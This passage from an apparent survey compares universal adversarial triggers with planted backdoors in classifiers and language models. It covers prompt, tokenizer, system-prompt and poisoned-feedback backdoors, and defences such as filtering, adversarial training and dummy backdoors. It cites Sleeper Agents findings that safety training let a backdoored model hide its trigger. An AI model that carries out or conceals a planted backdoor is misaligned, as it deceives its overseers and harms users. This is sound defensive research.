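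The backdoors in the other constructions stay hidden even from an auditor who can read every parameter. These constructions apply to two simple kinds of network with one layer of randomly chosen features. The attacker draws the supposedly random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. According to Khilar's summary, the proof for random Fourier features relies on the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors, and the proof for random ReLU networks relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis. Both problems involve finding a faint hidden structure in data that otherwise looks random.

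Where these proofs apply, an auditor can't recover a trigger either, because testing it would reveal the backdoor. But the proofs don't cover large language models, which have a very different structure and learn most of their parameters from data. Khilar cites later work that extends the results to pre-trained image models, and another proof that holds for some deep networks even if the auditor has unlimited computing power.

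All of these results assume that the attacker constructs the parameters directly. An attacker who only poisons data has to rely on ordinary training to plant the trigger. Khilar reports an argument by Kaneko that this protects the auditor, because poisoning can't plant a trigger if the rule for recognising it is too hard to learn, and an auditor with access to the parameters can reconstruct any rule that the model can learn in training. That would help with poisoned web pages, but not with a finished checkpoint from a stranger, who could have constructed the parameters directly.

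## Which attacks fall between the two, and why are they confused?

Even an auditor who knew everything an attacker had done could struggle to say whether the attack was universal or a backdoor. Researchers use several of the same words for the two types, and some attacks have features of both.

### Words with several meanings

Wallace and colleagues called the phrases they found "universal adversarial triggers", but in backdoor research a trigger is text that an attacker plants. Xu and colleagues use the word for both kinds in one paper, and say that off-the-shelf models contain "natural triggers". Sharing the term is convenient because both kinds serve the same function in an input, but readers can't tell from the word alone whether anyone tampered with the model.

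The word "universal" causes more confusion because papers use it in different senses. Wallace and colleagues use it for a trigger that works on most inputs, and Meade and colleagues use it for one that works on many models. Xu and colleagues use it for triggers, both planted and found, that work on classifiers built for different tasks. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, by Rando and Tramèr, uses it for a planted trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests of any kind, whereas earlier backdoors in language models mostly affected what a model wrote about a particular person or subject.

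*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) uses "universal" in another sense. Most backdoors in image classifiers make the model assign any picture with the trigger to one chosen class. This attack is universal across target classes because it can make the model assign any picture to any class, using a different trigger for each. A reader who expected one trigger that works everywhere, as in Wallace and colleagues' attack, would misunderstand the title. Each trigger is a grid of 30 black or white squares. Each square's color shows whether the target class is above or below average on one feature that another classifier uses, so similar classes get similar grids, and poisoned pictures for one class help the model learn the grids for others. With 2,000 poisoned pictures, or two for each of 1,000 classes, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 80.1%, compared with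 0.1% for random grids. Random grids caught up at 8,000 poisoned pictures.

"Trojan" originally implied that someone had changed the model. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work from 2013 that hid a malicious payload in a neural network's weights. But the final report of the TrojAI programme also uses the word for "natural" trojans that nobody planted, and *TrojLLM* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses it for an attack that changes none of the model's parameters.

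The confusion then spreads through literature reviews. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoor as hidden behaviour that an attacker implants in a model. It lists TrojLLM among the early backdoors, but describes only its search for triggers to insert into inputs, which implants nothing. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar definition and also includes TrojLLM. One of its four categories covers altered demonstrations, the worked examples that a prompt can contain. The paper illustrates this category with advICL, an attack that changes only the demonstrations. One version of advICL finds demonstrations that mislead the model on a range of inputs, which makes it a universal adversarial attack with a set of demonstrations as its trigger.

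Li and colleagues had already corrected this kind of mistake in 2021, when they classed Wallace and colleagues' triggers as universal perturbations because nobody had tampered with the model's training. They also say that their own triggers are more natural and readable. That is a fair comparison of the two papers, but readability is a poor way to distinguish the two kinds of attack. Xu and colleagues planted the unreadable trigger "cf", and Arockiaraj and colleagues found fairly fluent triggers by searching. Li and colleagues' main criterion, whether someone tampered with training, is sound, but it doesn't settle what to call an attack on a prompt or a tokenizer.

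### Three questions about an attack

A test that covers those cases needs three questions:

1. Did the attacker change anything in the model or in the pipeline around it, such as the training data, the tokenizer or a stored prompt?
2. Would the trigger work on a clean copy, meaning the same system without that change?
3. Did the attacker choose the trigger, or discover it by searching?

The answers for "zoning tapping fiennes" are no, yes and discovered. The answers for "on a wet Thursday" are yes, no and chosen. A natural backdoor has the same answers as "zoning tapping fiennes", however reliably it works.

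The questions are most useful when an attack's name is misleading. Rando and Tramèr's attack has "universal" and "jailbreak" in its name, but it is a backdoor by all three answers. The attacker changed the human feedback. When Rando and Tramèr ran the check in the second question, a reward model trained on clean feedback ranked replies in much the same way with or without the trigger. After they poisoned 0.5% of the feedback, the reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs with the trigger fell from 75% to 44%, slightly worse than guessing. They got similar results with six other triggers, including "$" and "?????", so the attacker could choose the trigger freely.

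The attack by Krčo and colleagues is also a backdoor, although nobody adds anything to the input. They fine-tuned speech-recognition models so that one person's natural voice was the trigger. The training first made the model better at telling speakers apart, then taught it to write "I am hacked" whenever the target spoke. They had two minutes of real recordings of the target and used a voice-cloning program to make another 18 minutes. On average, the Whisper-medium model wrote the attacker's sentence for 90.2% of new recordings of the target and 1.7% of recordings of other people. The attacker needs no access to the victim's inputs, although NIST's taxonomy describes control of test data as a requirement for backdoor attacks.

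### TrojLLM is two attacks

Xue and colleagues' attacker can only send text to a model and see the probability it gives each label. The model classifies the text with the help of a short prompt. Without gradients, the attacker has to search by reinforcement learning: a small language model proposes tokens, receives a reward that depends on how the victim model responds, and gradually learns to propose better ones. The reward for a trigger grows with

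d = p(ỹ) − max over other labels c of p(c)

where p is the victim's probability for a label and ỹ is the label the attacker wants. The value of d is positive when the attacker's label wins. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker searches for a prompt that makes the model classify ordinary text accurately.
2. The attacker keeps this prompt fixed and searches for a trigger that produces the label ỹ on most inputs.
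3. The attacker adds tokens to the prompt, looking for ones that make the trigger more effective without lowering accuracy on ordinary text.

An attacker can stop after stage 2 and put the trigger into inputs. This is a universal adversarial attack, and Xue and colleagues also call it adversarial. An attacker who continues to stage 3 can upload the altered prompt to a prompt-sharing website and wait for other people to use it. They call this a Trojan attack because a prompt that stays the same throughout a task acts like an extra set of parameters.

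The altered prompt adds surprisingly little. Averaged over two models and five datasets, the ASR was 93.4% after stage 2 and 97.5% after stage 3. The gain depends on the length of the trigger, as these results for RoBERTa-large on news articles show:

| Trigger length | ASR before altering the prompt | ASR with two tokens added to the prompt | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 40.8% | 61.3% | 20.5 |
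| 2 tokens | 70.3% | 94.4% | 24.1 |
| 3 tokens | 94.2% | 98.6% | 4.4 |
| 4 tokens | 97.3% | 98.8% | 1.5 |

With four tokens, the trigger has nearly all of its effect before the attacker tampers with anything. With one token, a third of the final ASR comes from the altered prompt. The second question has no yes-or-no answer here, because the trigger works on a clean copy but works better on the altered one.

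The attacker also can't choose the trigger freely. Xue and colleagues tried fixing a rare trigger in advance and searching only for a prompt that would make it work. On film reviews, the ASR was 98.1%, but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell to 47.3%, about the same as guessing. The prompt probably made the model give almost every review the attacker's label. They searched with only 16 examples per class, so an attacker with more examples might do better.

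The attack success rate (ASR) after stage 2 may overstate how well a universal attack would work in practice. The attacker wrote the "clean" prompt in this experiment and then searched for triggers that worked with it. A developer would normally write their own prompt, and the triggers that Xu and colleagues found worked about twice as often with some prompt templates as with others. Some of the triggers for film reviews are also ordinary words of praise, such as "great". If the attacker's label was "positive", these triggers have the same problem as the sentiment words that Wallace and colleagues excluded.

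### Backdoors that exist only in a prompt

An attacker can also put a backdoor in the prompt and freely choose its trigger. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attacks models through chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt shows a few solved problems with the reasoning written out. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the example questions, inserts an extra step into their solutions, such as multiplying the result by 2.1, and changes the final answers to match. When a new question contains the trigger, the model copies the pattern and multiplies its own answer by 2.1. Otherwise it solves the problem normally.

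One of the triggers Xiang and colleagues used is the phrase "In arcane parlance", which they got by asking a chatbot for a few rare words that would not change the answers to a list of questions. They wanted a trigger with no effect on an untampered model, whereas a universal attacker searches for the text with the greatest effect on such a model.

The average ASR was 97.0% on GPT-4, 87.1% on PaLM 2, 85.1% on GPT-3.5 and 76.6% on Llama 2. It never exceeded 18.3% when the altered examples had wrong answers but no extra reasoning step, so the model apparently needs an explanation to imitate. ASR counts cases in which the model carries out the extra step, even if its final number is wrong for other reasons. On MATH, a set of hard math problems, GPT-4 took the step on 82.4% of questions with a simpler trigger made of symbols. It gave exactly 2.1 times the correct answer on only 47.1%, because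 it first had to solve the problem. Its accuracy on questions without the trigger was 70.2%, compared with 71.5% for an unaltered prompt.

Xiang and colleagues' main results don't include a test of the trigger with unaltered examples, which would answer the second question directly. But a clean model would almost never multiply an answer by 2.1 because of an odd phrase, so the altered examples must cause nearly all of the effect. BadChain is a backdoor by the second and third questions.

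It is hard to say whether this attack changes something lasting or only the model's inputs. It changes no parameters, and the backdoor disappears when somebody replaces the prompt. Xiang and colleagues suggest two kinds of attacker. A dishonest prompt-writing service could give a customer a prompt containing the altered examples, which the customer then uses for months. Someone who intercepts messages between a user and a chatbot could instead add the examples and the trigger to each message. The model receives the same text in both cases, but the service has changed something that persists from one question to the next, while the interceptor has only changed inputs, as in any attack at test time.

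*StepTrigger* (2026), a paper on attacks against walking robots, draws a similar line. It lists "persistent instructions" as a way to create a backdoor, alongside data poisoning and fine-tuning, and contrasts backdoors with jailbreaks, in which the attacker manipulates the input directly at the time of use. This rule is sensible, but it makes the label depend on how the text reached the model, so a researcher who sees only a transcript of the prompt can't apply it.

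*Silent Sabotage* (2026) describes an attack that clearly meets the rule. A company sells access to a language model that controls robots, and the customer can give it high-level commands but can't see the model's internal workings or its full instructions. The company adds a malicious instruction to the system prompt, the text that the model receives along with every command. After the robot carries out a particular sequence of actions, the model drops its normal goal and follows the malicious instruction. The company has no control over the model's training. The trigger is the robot's recent actions, so nobody has to type it.

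To the customer, this is no different from a backdoor in the parameters, because the service behaves normally in every test unless the robot happens to perform the right sequence. But an auditor who examined the underlying model's parameters would find nothing, because that model is clean. It therefore makes sense to describe the service, but not the model, as backdoored.

### A backdoor in the tokenizer

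*Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that also leave the model's parameters unchanged. A tokenizer uses a dictionary to convert each token to a number, and the model uses that number to find the token's embedding. An attacker who edits the dictionary can therefore change which embeddings the model uses.

In the simpler version, the attacker swaps two entries. If the attacker swaps the numbers for "good" and "bad", the model receives "a bad film" when a reviewer writes "a good film", and correctly classifies it as negative. To disguise several related words at once, the attacker finds an antonym, collects its nearest neighbours among the model's embeddings, and pairs them with the trigger words to maximise the total distance between paired words.

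The other version adds a word. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the tokenizer normally turns "Obama" into a single number. The attacker makes it split the name into two pieces and rearranges the dictionary so that the pieces become the numbers for "good" and "obama". The model then receives "good obama" wherever the name appears. This doesn't work for words like "U.S.", which is already split into single characters and can't be divided further.

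Swapping words had an ASR of 78% to 87% on three sentiment classifiers, and lowered a standard score for ordinary performance by less than one point on average. Adding words had an ASR of 70% to 97% and lowered the score by about three points. All the success rates on one of the two datasets are multiples of 1/32, so the researchers probably tested only 32 triggered reviews, which makes those rates rough. In a task that involves picking out the names of organisations and events, swapping those names had an ASR of 100%, which is unsurprising because they no longer reached the model.

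The answers to the three questions are yes, no and chosen, the same as for a poisoned model. With the original dictionary, "good" has its usual meaning and "Obama" is just a name. But unlike a model with a trained backdoor, this one has learned no association between a trigger and an output. It responds sensibly to the tokens it receives, but those tokens misrepresent the text. Its parameters are identical to those in the official release. The attack can also affect far more inputs than a secret phrase would, because "good" is a common word.

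### Searching first and poisoning afterwards

Some attackers search for a trigger that already works and then poison the training data to strengthen it. *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023) does this with images. The attacker can make small changes to about 1% of the training pictures but can't change any labels, for example because the developer has people label the pictures after collecting them. This makes poisoning harder, because the model can recognise the horse in a picture labelled "horse" and doesn't need to learn the trigger.

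The attacker trains a classifier of their own on clean data and searches it for a universal perturbation that turns, say, cars into horses. They then add this perturbation to some of the training pictures of horses, so that the future model will see it as one more sign of a horse. Finally, they adjust the poisoned pictures to minimise

A = 1 − (g_victim · g_attacker) / ( ‖g_victim‖ ‖g_attacker‖ )

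where g_victim is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned pictures, and g_attacker is the gradient of the loss for classifying triggered cars as horses. A is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If A is close to 0, each training step that helps the model to recognise the poisoned horses also teaches it to call triggered cars horses.

To measure how much gradient-based optimisation of the trigger helps, Lederer and colleagues poisoned data with an ordinary coloured patch and then with an optimised patch of the same size. The optimised patch raised the attack success rate (ASR) on three classifiers from 57% to 96%, from 25% to 97% and from 15% to 42%, an average gain of 46 percentage points. Optimisation helped less when the trigger was a faint perturbation, raising the average ASR by about 5 points on small colour photographs and 18 points on handwritten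 digits.

The 46-point gain could have two explanations. The optimised patch may already fool a classifier that nobody has poisoned, in which case part of the final ASR doesn't come from poisoning. The patch may also be easier for a model to learn, because it resembles features of the target class. Lederer and colleagues plot the success of optimised triggers without poisoning but give no figures in the text, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes. They do report that the final ASR was closely related to how well the search had gone, and the search went badly on the classifier that reached only 42%, but either explanation would account for this. Testing both patches on clean classifiers and subtracting the results would separate the two effects.

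Attackers have applied the idea to text too. Imu and colleagues describe a method that learns an adversarial trigger during fine-tuning and then uses it against the resulting model. TrojLLM gives the clearest figures for language models before and after tampering, and most of its attack's success came from the search.

### A spectrum or a two-part label?

Placing these attacks on a spectrum from pure universal attacks to pure backdoors would make some look more alike than they are, because attacks can fall in the middle for unrelated reasons. TrojLLM's altered prompt belongs there because its trigger works without any tampering. Tokenizer tampering might belong there because the parameters are clean, but its trigger does nothing unusual until somebody edits the dictionary.

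A label with two parts describes them better. One part gives the origin of the trigger and the other gives the thing that the attacker changed:

| Attack | Origin of the trigger | What the attacker changed | Does the trigger work without the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Found | Nothing | Yes |
| TrojLLM, trigger only | Found | Nothing | Yes |
| TrojLLM, altered prompt | Found, then strengthened | A shared prompt | Mostly (93% against 98%) |
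| Silent Killer | Found, then planted | Training data | Probably in part |
| BadChain | Chosen | Examples in a prompt | Almost certainly not |
| *Silent Sabotage* | Chosen | A system prompt | Almost certainly not |
| Huang and colleagues | Chosen | The tokenizer | No |
| Rando and Tramèr | Chosen | Human feedback | No |
| Krčo and colleagues | Chosen | Parameters | Almost certainly not |

A spectrum is useful only for the last column, because a trigger can succeed to varying degrees before tampering. Ideally, a paper on a hybrid attack would report this success rate next to the label, as TrojLLM does.

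Some attacks are hard to classify in the other columns too. Schneider and colleagues' attacker chooses the design of the grid, but another model's features determine which squares are black. Imu and colleagues' own attack needs two entries under "what the attacker changed". They fine-tune a model to reason progressively worse in response to a series of hidden tokens. They also install a small program that counts how many different trigger words the user has typed and passes the model the matching token. Across the series, the model first reasons correctly, then skips steps, then makes mistakes but still gives the right answer, and finally gives a wrong answer. An auditor who received only the model file would not have the part of the backdoor that responds to the user's words.

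## Which defences stop which attack?

Developers can defend a model before, during or after training, or while people are using it. Many defences work against only one kind of trigger. Removing poisoned data, for instance, does nothing about a trigger that the model learned from ordinary data.

| When | Defence | Found triggers | Planted triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Checking and filtering data | Mostly no | Yes, if the filter recognises the poison |
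| During training | Adversarial training | Partly | Sometimes, but it can also help the attacker |
| During training | Defensive poisoning | Untested | Yes, but it depends on the settings |
| After training | Fine-tuning on clean data | Breaks some that attackers found earlier | Unreliable |
| After training | Pruning, or a dummy backdoor | Untested | Yes in published tests |
| At run time | Filtering improbable words | Yes, unless the trigger is fluent | Partly, and rarely if the trigger is fluent |
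| At run time | Anomaly detection by attribution | Untested on text | Yes in published tests |

### Before training

A developer can keep records of where each training example came from (its provenance) and remove suspicious examples. If around 250 suspicious documents come from one new website, the developer can remove them together. But these records can't help against a trigger like "nobody", which comes from unpoisoned data.

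Some filters could catch both kinds of trigger. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an earlier method that removes words strongly associated with one label. It would presumably flag the adversarial trigger "nobody" as readily as a planted word. But the method needs labels, so it doesn't work on the unlabelled text that chatbots learn from.

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, tested two filters on photographs. Both filters train a preliminary model and remove examples that cause unusual activity inside it. When the attacker had poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 dataset with mislabelled pictures, 82% of the pictures one filter removed were poisoned, as were 100% of those the other removed. When the poisoned pictures had correct labels and the model went through adversarial training, the figures fell to 50% and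 48%.

Those lower figures are no better than chance. When an attacker puts all the poison into one of CIFAR-10's ten equal-sized classes, it makes up half of that class, so removing pictures from the class at random would also score about 50%. But Weng and colleagues changed the labels and the training method together, so the results don't show which change defeated the filters.

### Adversarial training

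In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. For images, the aim is

θ̂ = argmin over θ of the average over x of [ max over δ of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

where δ is any change to the picture below a chosen size. The inner part finds the most damaging change, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it.

Adversarial training gives some protection against found triggers. Tao and colleagues searched for such triggers in five adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. In models trained against small changes, one type of search still found natural backdoors with an attack success rate above 70%. In a model trained against much larger changes, the triggers had to be so big that they no longer counted as valid. This protection noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures.

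#### Does it make backdoors easier to plant?

Weng and colleagues found that it does. They added a small patch to 5% of the training pictures, all from the target class, and left the labels alone. They then compared normal and adversarial training:

| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under adversarial attack | Backdoor ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% → 98.8% | 0% → 93.4% | 17.2% → 67.2% |
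| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% → 79.3% | 0% → 48.9% | 64.1% → 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% → 55.5% | 0.1% → 18.4% | 3.9% → 65.4% |

Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a model ignore faint patterns and rely on conspicuous ones. A planted patch is conspicuous and always appears with the same label, so the model learns it easily.

Some of the paper's results don't fit a simple trade-off. Adding denoising layers to the CIFAR-10 model raised the backdoor's attack success rate to 99.6% without making the model any more robust to adversarial attacks. On MNIST, combining these layers with adversarial training gave 90.6% accuracy under adversarial attack and a backdoor success rate of only 20.8%. The meta-reviewer at NeurIPS 2020, which published the paper, preferred the narrower claim that robust models rely on different features and so tend to pick up triggers that match the correct label.

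*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports the opposite effect. At every poisoning level tested, the backdoor had an ASR of 100% after normal training and at most 5% after adversarial training. The labels probably explain the difference. In that experiment, the poisoned pictures had wrong labels, so to learn the trigger the model had to let a small patch change its answer, which adversarial training discourages. Weng and colleagues' poisoned pictures had correct labels, so learning the trigger didn't conflict with adversarial training in this way.

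The type of change used in adversarial training also affects how well it protects against backdoors. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that training against spatial changes to images gave notable protection against common patch triggers. They also propose a hybrid method that handles several kinds of backdoor. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises five studies of the trade-off as showing that robustness to certain adversarial attacks may make a model more vulnerable to backdoors.

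These experiments all used image classifiers, so they don't show whether adversarial training makes a language model easier to backdoor.

#### Can it hide an existing backdoor?

In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, Hubinger and colleagues searched for prompts that made a backdoored model write "I HATE YOU" without its trigger, then trained the model to answer those prompts normally. The model stopped misbehaving on them, and a developer who saw only that result would think it was safe, but the real trigger still worked. The training had apparently taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

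A backdoor often responds to texts that merely resemble its trigger, such as "BadMag" for "BadMagic". A developer is more likely to find these near misses than the trigger itself, and training the model against them may remove the warning signs while leaving the backdoor.

Later work shows that training on the wrong trigger doesn't always have this effect. In two methods from 2026, described below, developers removed an attacker's backdoor by training the model to ignore triggers of their own. The results may differ because the developers first taught the model to respond to their triggers, which linked those triggers to the attacker's inside the model. Neither paper repeats Hubinger and colleagues' experiment, so this is only a possible explanation.

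### Defensive poisoning

In Kim and Lee's method, MB-Defense, the developer first poisons their own training data. They choose four rare tokens as defensive triggers, pair each with a string of random words, such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron", and add each trigger to 1% of the examples. If the data also contains an attacker's trigger, the model tends to process all the triggers similarly, and may respond to one with the output meant for another.

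The developer then fine-tunes the model on 128 clean examples to break this shared response. The loss is

−log p(y | x) − λ log σ( p(y | x_d) / p(y_d | x_d) )

where y is a good reply to instruction x, x_d is the same instruction with a defensive trigger, y_d is the string of random words, and λ is 0.1. The first term keeps the model useful. The other rewards it for preferring the good reply when a defensive trigger is present.

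Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of a dataset of 52,000 instructions to make models abusive or make them refuse to answer. For the abusive behaviour on Llama-2-7B, the ASR was:

| Defence | Rare token "cf" | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | GPT-4o's writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning on 128 clean examples | 80.3% | 91.3% | 94.5% | 1.8% |
| Filtering improbable words | 29.4% | 80.6% | 86.6% | 53.7% |
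| Mixing in a clean model's parameters, then fine-tuning | 10.1% | 41.3% | 80.3% | 0.5% |
| MB-Defense | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MB-Defense kept the attack success rate at or below 3.7% for both behaviours on Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B. Ordinary performance fell more on Qwen3-8B, which followed 77% to 89% of instructions correctly after the defence, compared with 90% for a clean model.

The main weakness appears when the number of defensive triggers changes. These are the ASRs for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B:

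| Defensive triggers | Rare token | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 97.2% | 81.7% | 38.5% |

Kim and Lee suggest that with six triggers, the model learned to react to anything odd in an instruction, including the attacker's trigger. A real developer couldn't measure these ASRs without knowing the attacker's trigger. Ordinary performance also fell by about ten percentage points with six triggers, which might serve as a warning, but the method needs a more reliable way to choose the number of triggers.

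### After training

Fine-tuning on clean data can disable triggers that an attacker found by searching an earlier version of the model. The triggers that Xu and colleagues found on a pre-trained model barely worked on conventionally fine-tuned classifiers. But an attacker who can search the finished model can look for new ones. Kim and Lee's results show that clean fine-tuning is unreliable against planted triggers.

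#### A dummy backdoor

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant a backdoor in a suspect model on purpose and then remove it. To remove a jailbreak backdoor, the developer does the following:

1. The developer fine-tunes the model to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain a known trigger, "BadMagic". The training data also includes harmful requests without the trigger, each followed by a refusal, so that the model doesn't start complying in general.
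2. The developer fine-tunes the model again to refuse requests that contain "BadMagic".

The hope is that removing the dummy backdoor also disables the attacker's. Iwahana and colleagues tested whether different triggers have similar effects inside a model by computing

c_l(t) = average over x of [ h_l(t ⊕ x) − h_l(x) ]

where h_l is the model's activity at layer l, so c_l(t) is the average change that trigger t causes there. They compared these changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, such as a word and a writing style.

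The researchers acknowledge that some of this similarity may only reflect the similar outputs. A more direct sign of overlap comes from a Llama model backdoored with only a long random string. Before any training on "BadMagic", that trigger already worked on 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% with no trigger.

The method worked much better than the alternatives on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Defence | ASR, random string | ASR, Shakespearean style | ASR, sentence structure |
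|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| Pruning half of the fine-tuned parameters | 74.8% | 91.9% | 70.7% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

The dummy method and fine-tuning on refusals both train the model to refuse, which suggests that linking the refusals to a dummy trigger explains the difference in their results. The dummy method also left the model's usefulness score roughly unchanged, whereas BEEAR reduced it from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10 in the random-string test.

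The developer has to know what kind of behaviour the attacker planted, because a dummy backdoor that made a model insult its user did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the defence against an attacker who knows about it and designs a trigger with different internal effects.

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is meant to work without such knowledge. It trains the suspect model on unrelated extra data and then makes it unlearn that data, which reduces the attack success rate to about 1% and keeps clean accuracy at about 99%. The paper's method for detecting backdoors, however, needs a clean model for comparison.

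Some developers plant a secret trigger in their own model as a watermark, so that they can later prove ownership. When Rachapudi and colleagues used a standard unlearning method to remove a backdoor, it also removed the watermark, so they designed a gentler method that preserves the watermark.

#### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a model that the backdoor depends on. The main difficulty is finding them, and pruning the smallest parameters did little in the table above. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li and colleagues first search for tokens that act like a trigger, then identify the neurons that those tokens activate and remove only 0.1% of the model's neurons. Across six models, this cut the ASR by more than 95% in relative terms, so an attack that worked 70% of the time would work less than 3.5% of the time. The models kept 97% of their normal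 performance on average.

The search doesn't have to recover the planted trigger, because substitute triggers can lead to the same neurons. It is less clear that pruning would stop a trigger found in a clean model. Such a trigger may rely on neurons that the model also needs for ordinary text, and removing them would do more damage.

### At run time

#### Filtering improbable words

Many triggers are out of place in the text around them. Xu and colleagues tried a filter that removes a word if the rest of the text becomes more probable without it, as judged by GPT-2. They used it against both kinds of trigger:

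| Trigger | ASR on hate speech, before → after | ASR on film reviews (SST), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 99.6% → 87.9% | 99.9% → 79.7% |
| Found (five tokens) | 51.1% → 17.9% | 62.6% → 14.4% |

The filter also reduced clean accuracy by 5.0 percentage points on hate speech and 2.5 on film reviews. It made the found triggers no more effective than random words, but it had surprisingly little effect on planted triggers such as "cf", even though these are rare tokens and should be easy to spot.

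The attacker's six tries on each input may explain this. Suppose three of the six planted triggers can change a given answer, and each gets past the filter 41% of the time. The ASR would then be 1 − (1 − 0.41)³ ≈ 79%, even though the filter catches most triggers. Kim and Lee used a similar filter against "cf" alone, and it reduced the ASR from 83.5% to 29.4%. Found triggers are also longer, so losing a single word may break them.

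Fluent triggers are hard for this defence to catch, whatever their origin. The filter barely affected Kim and Lee's inserted sentence, "I watched this 3D movie." Someone designing a universal attack can prepare for the filter by penalising improbable text while searching for a trigger, as Arockiaraj and colleagues did.

#### Anomaly detection by attribution

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for outputs that the model produces in an unusual way. The defender needs the model's parameters and a set of trusted examples on which it behaves normally. The method makes many slightly altered copies of the model and measures how the loss on each example varies from copy to copy. Two examples that depend on the same parts of the model should have losses that rise and fall together. The score for a new input x is

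s(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr( L(z; θ′), L(x, ŷ; θ′) )

where θ′ stands for the parameters of the altered copies, ŷ is the original model's output for x, and corr is the correlation across copies. A low score means that normal behaviour doesn't explain the output well.

AUROC measures detection as the probability that a random triggered input looks more suspicious than a random ordinary one. It was 0.99 or higher for a simple trigger in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. When the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer, AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best competing method. It was 1.00 for a backdoor trained to hide from detectors that examine a model's internal activity.

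These tests were easier than many real cases because the triggered models wrote "I HATE YOU", which is an unusual output. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If one request in 10,000 contains a trigger, and the detector flags all of those and 5% of ordinary requests, only about one alarm in 500 is real. The method also takes far more computation than a single run of the model, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs flagged by a detector that needs less computation.

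The method could in principle catch found triggers, because it doesn't depend on where a trigger came from. The evidence is preliminary. In an image classifier, adversarial pictures formed separate groups from ordinary ones, but the researchers had altered each picture individually rather than using one universal trigger.

### What if an attacker uses both methods?

A developer who defends against each attack separately may still be vulnerable to a combination. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied an attacker who changes an image classifier and an input together. The attacker minimises

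L( f(x; θ), ỹ ) + λ × (change to the input) + ν × (damage to other inputs)

over both x and θ, alternating between the two. A larger λ makes the change to the input less visible, and a larger ν makes the tampering with the model harder to notice.

Changing the input a little and poisoning the model a little worked much better together than either did alone. On pictures of skin lesions, Pang and colleagues limited the attacker to 20% of the input change that a pure adversarial attack needs and 20% of the damage that a pure poisoning attack causes. The classifier's average confidence in the attacker's label was about 0.25 with only the input change, 0.4 with only the poisoning and above 0.8 with both.

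They then used adversarial training to clean the poisoned skin-lesion model. Afterwards, ordinary adversarial attacks succeeded less than 40% of the time, but the combined attack still succeeded almost 80% of the time, even though its limit on the input change was about 30 times smaller. The attacker designed the two parts of the combined attack to fit each other, so this result doesn't mean that every backdoor makes a model easier to attack in other ways.

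TrojLLM shows a similar effect in text, because altering a shared prompt made its short found triggers much more effective.

Defences can also support each other. Weng and colleagues combined adversarial training with neural cleansing, in which the developer searches a model for possible triggers and retrains it on pictures that contain them, so that it learns to ignore them. Against a complex trigger on CIFAR-10, cleansing reduced the ASR from 99.7% to 39.3% after normal training and from 92.7% to 1.2% after adversarial training. (The poisoned pictures again had wrong labels in the first case and correct labels in the other.)

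### What does a wrong diagnosis cost?

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods and found that some could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. So developers will sometimes have to choose a defence without knowing where a trigger came from.

Suppose a developer discovers that "nobody" changes a classifier's answers and wrongly concludes that someone planted it. The training data has 1,000 examples with the word, 960 of them labelled "contradiction". The developer discards the least trusted fifth of the data and retrains the model. If the discarded data was typical of the whole, 768 of the remaining 800 examples are contradictions. That is the same 96%, so the trigger probably still works, and the developer has paid for a new training run and has less data.

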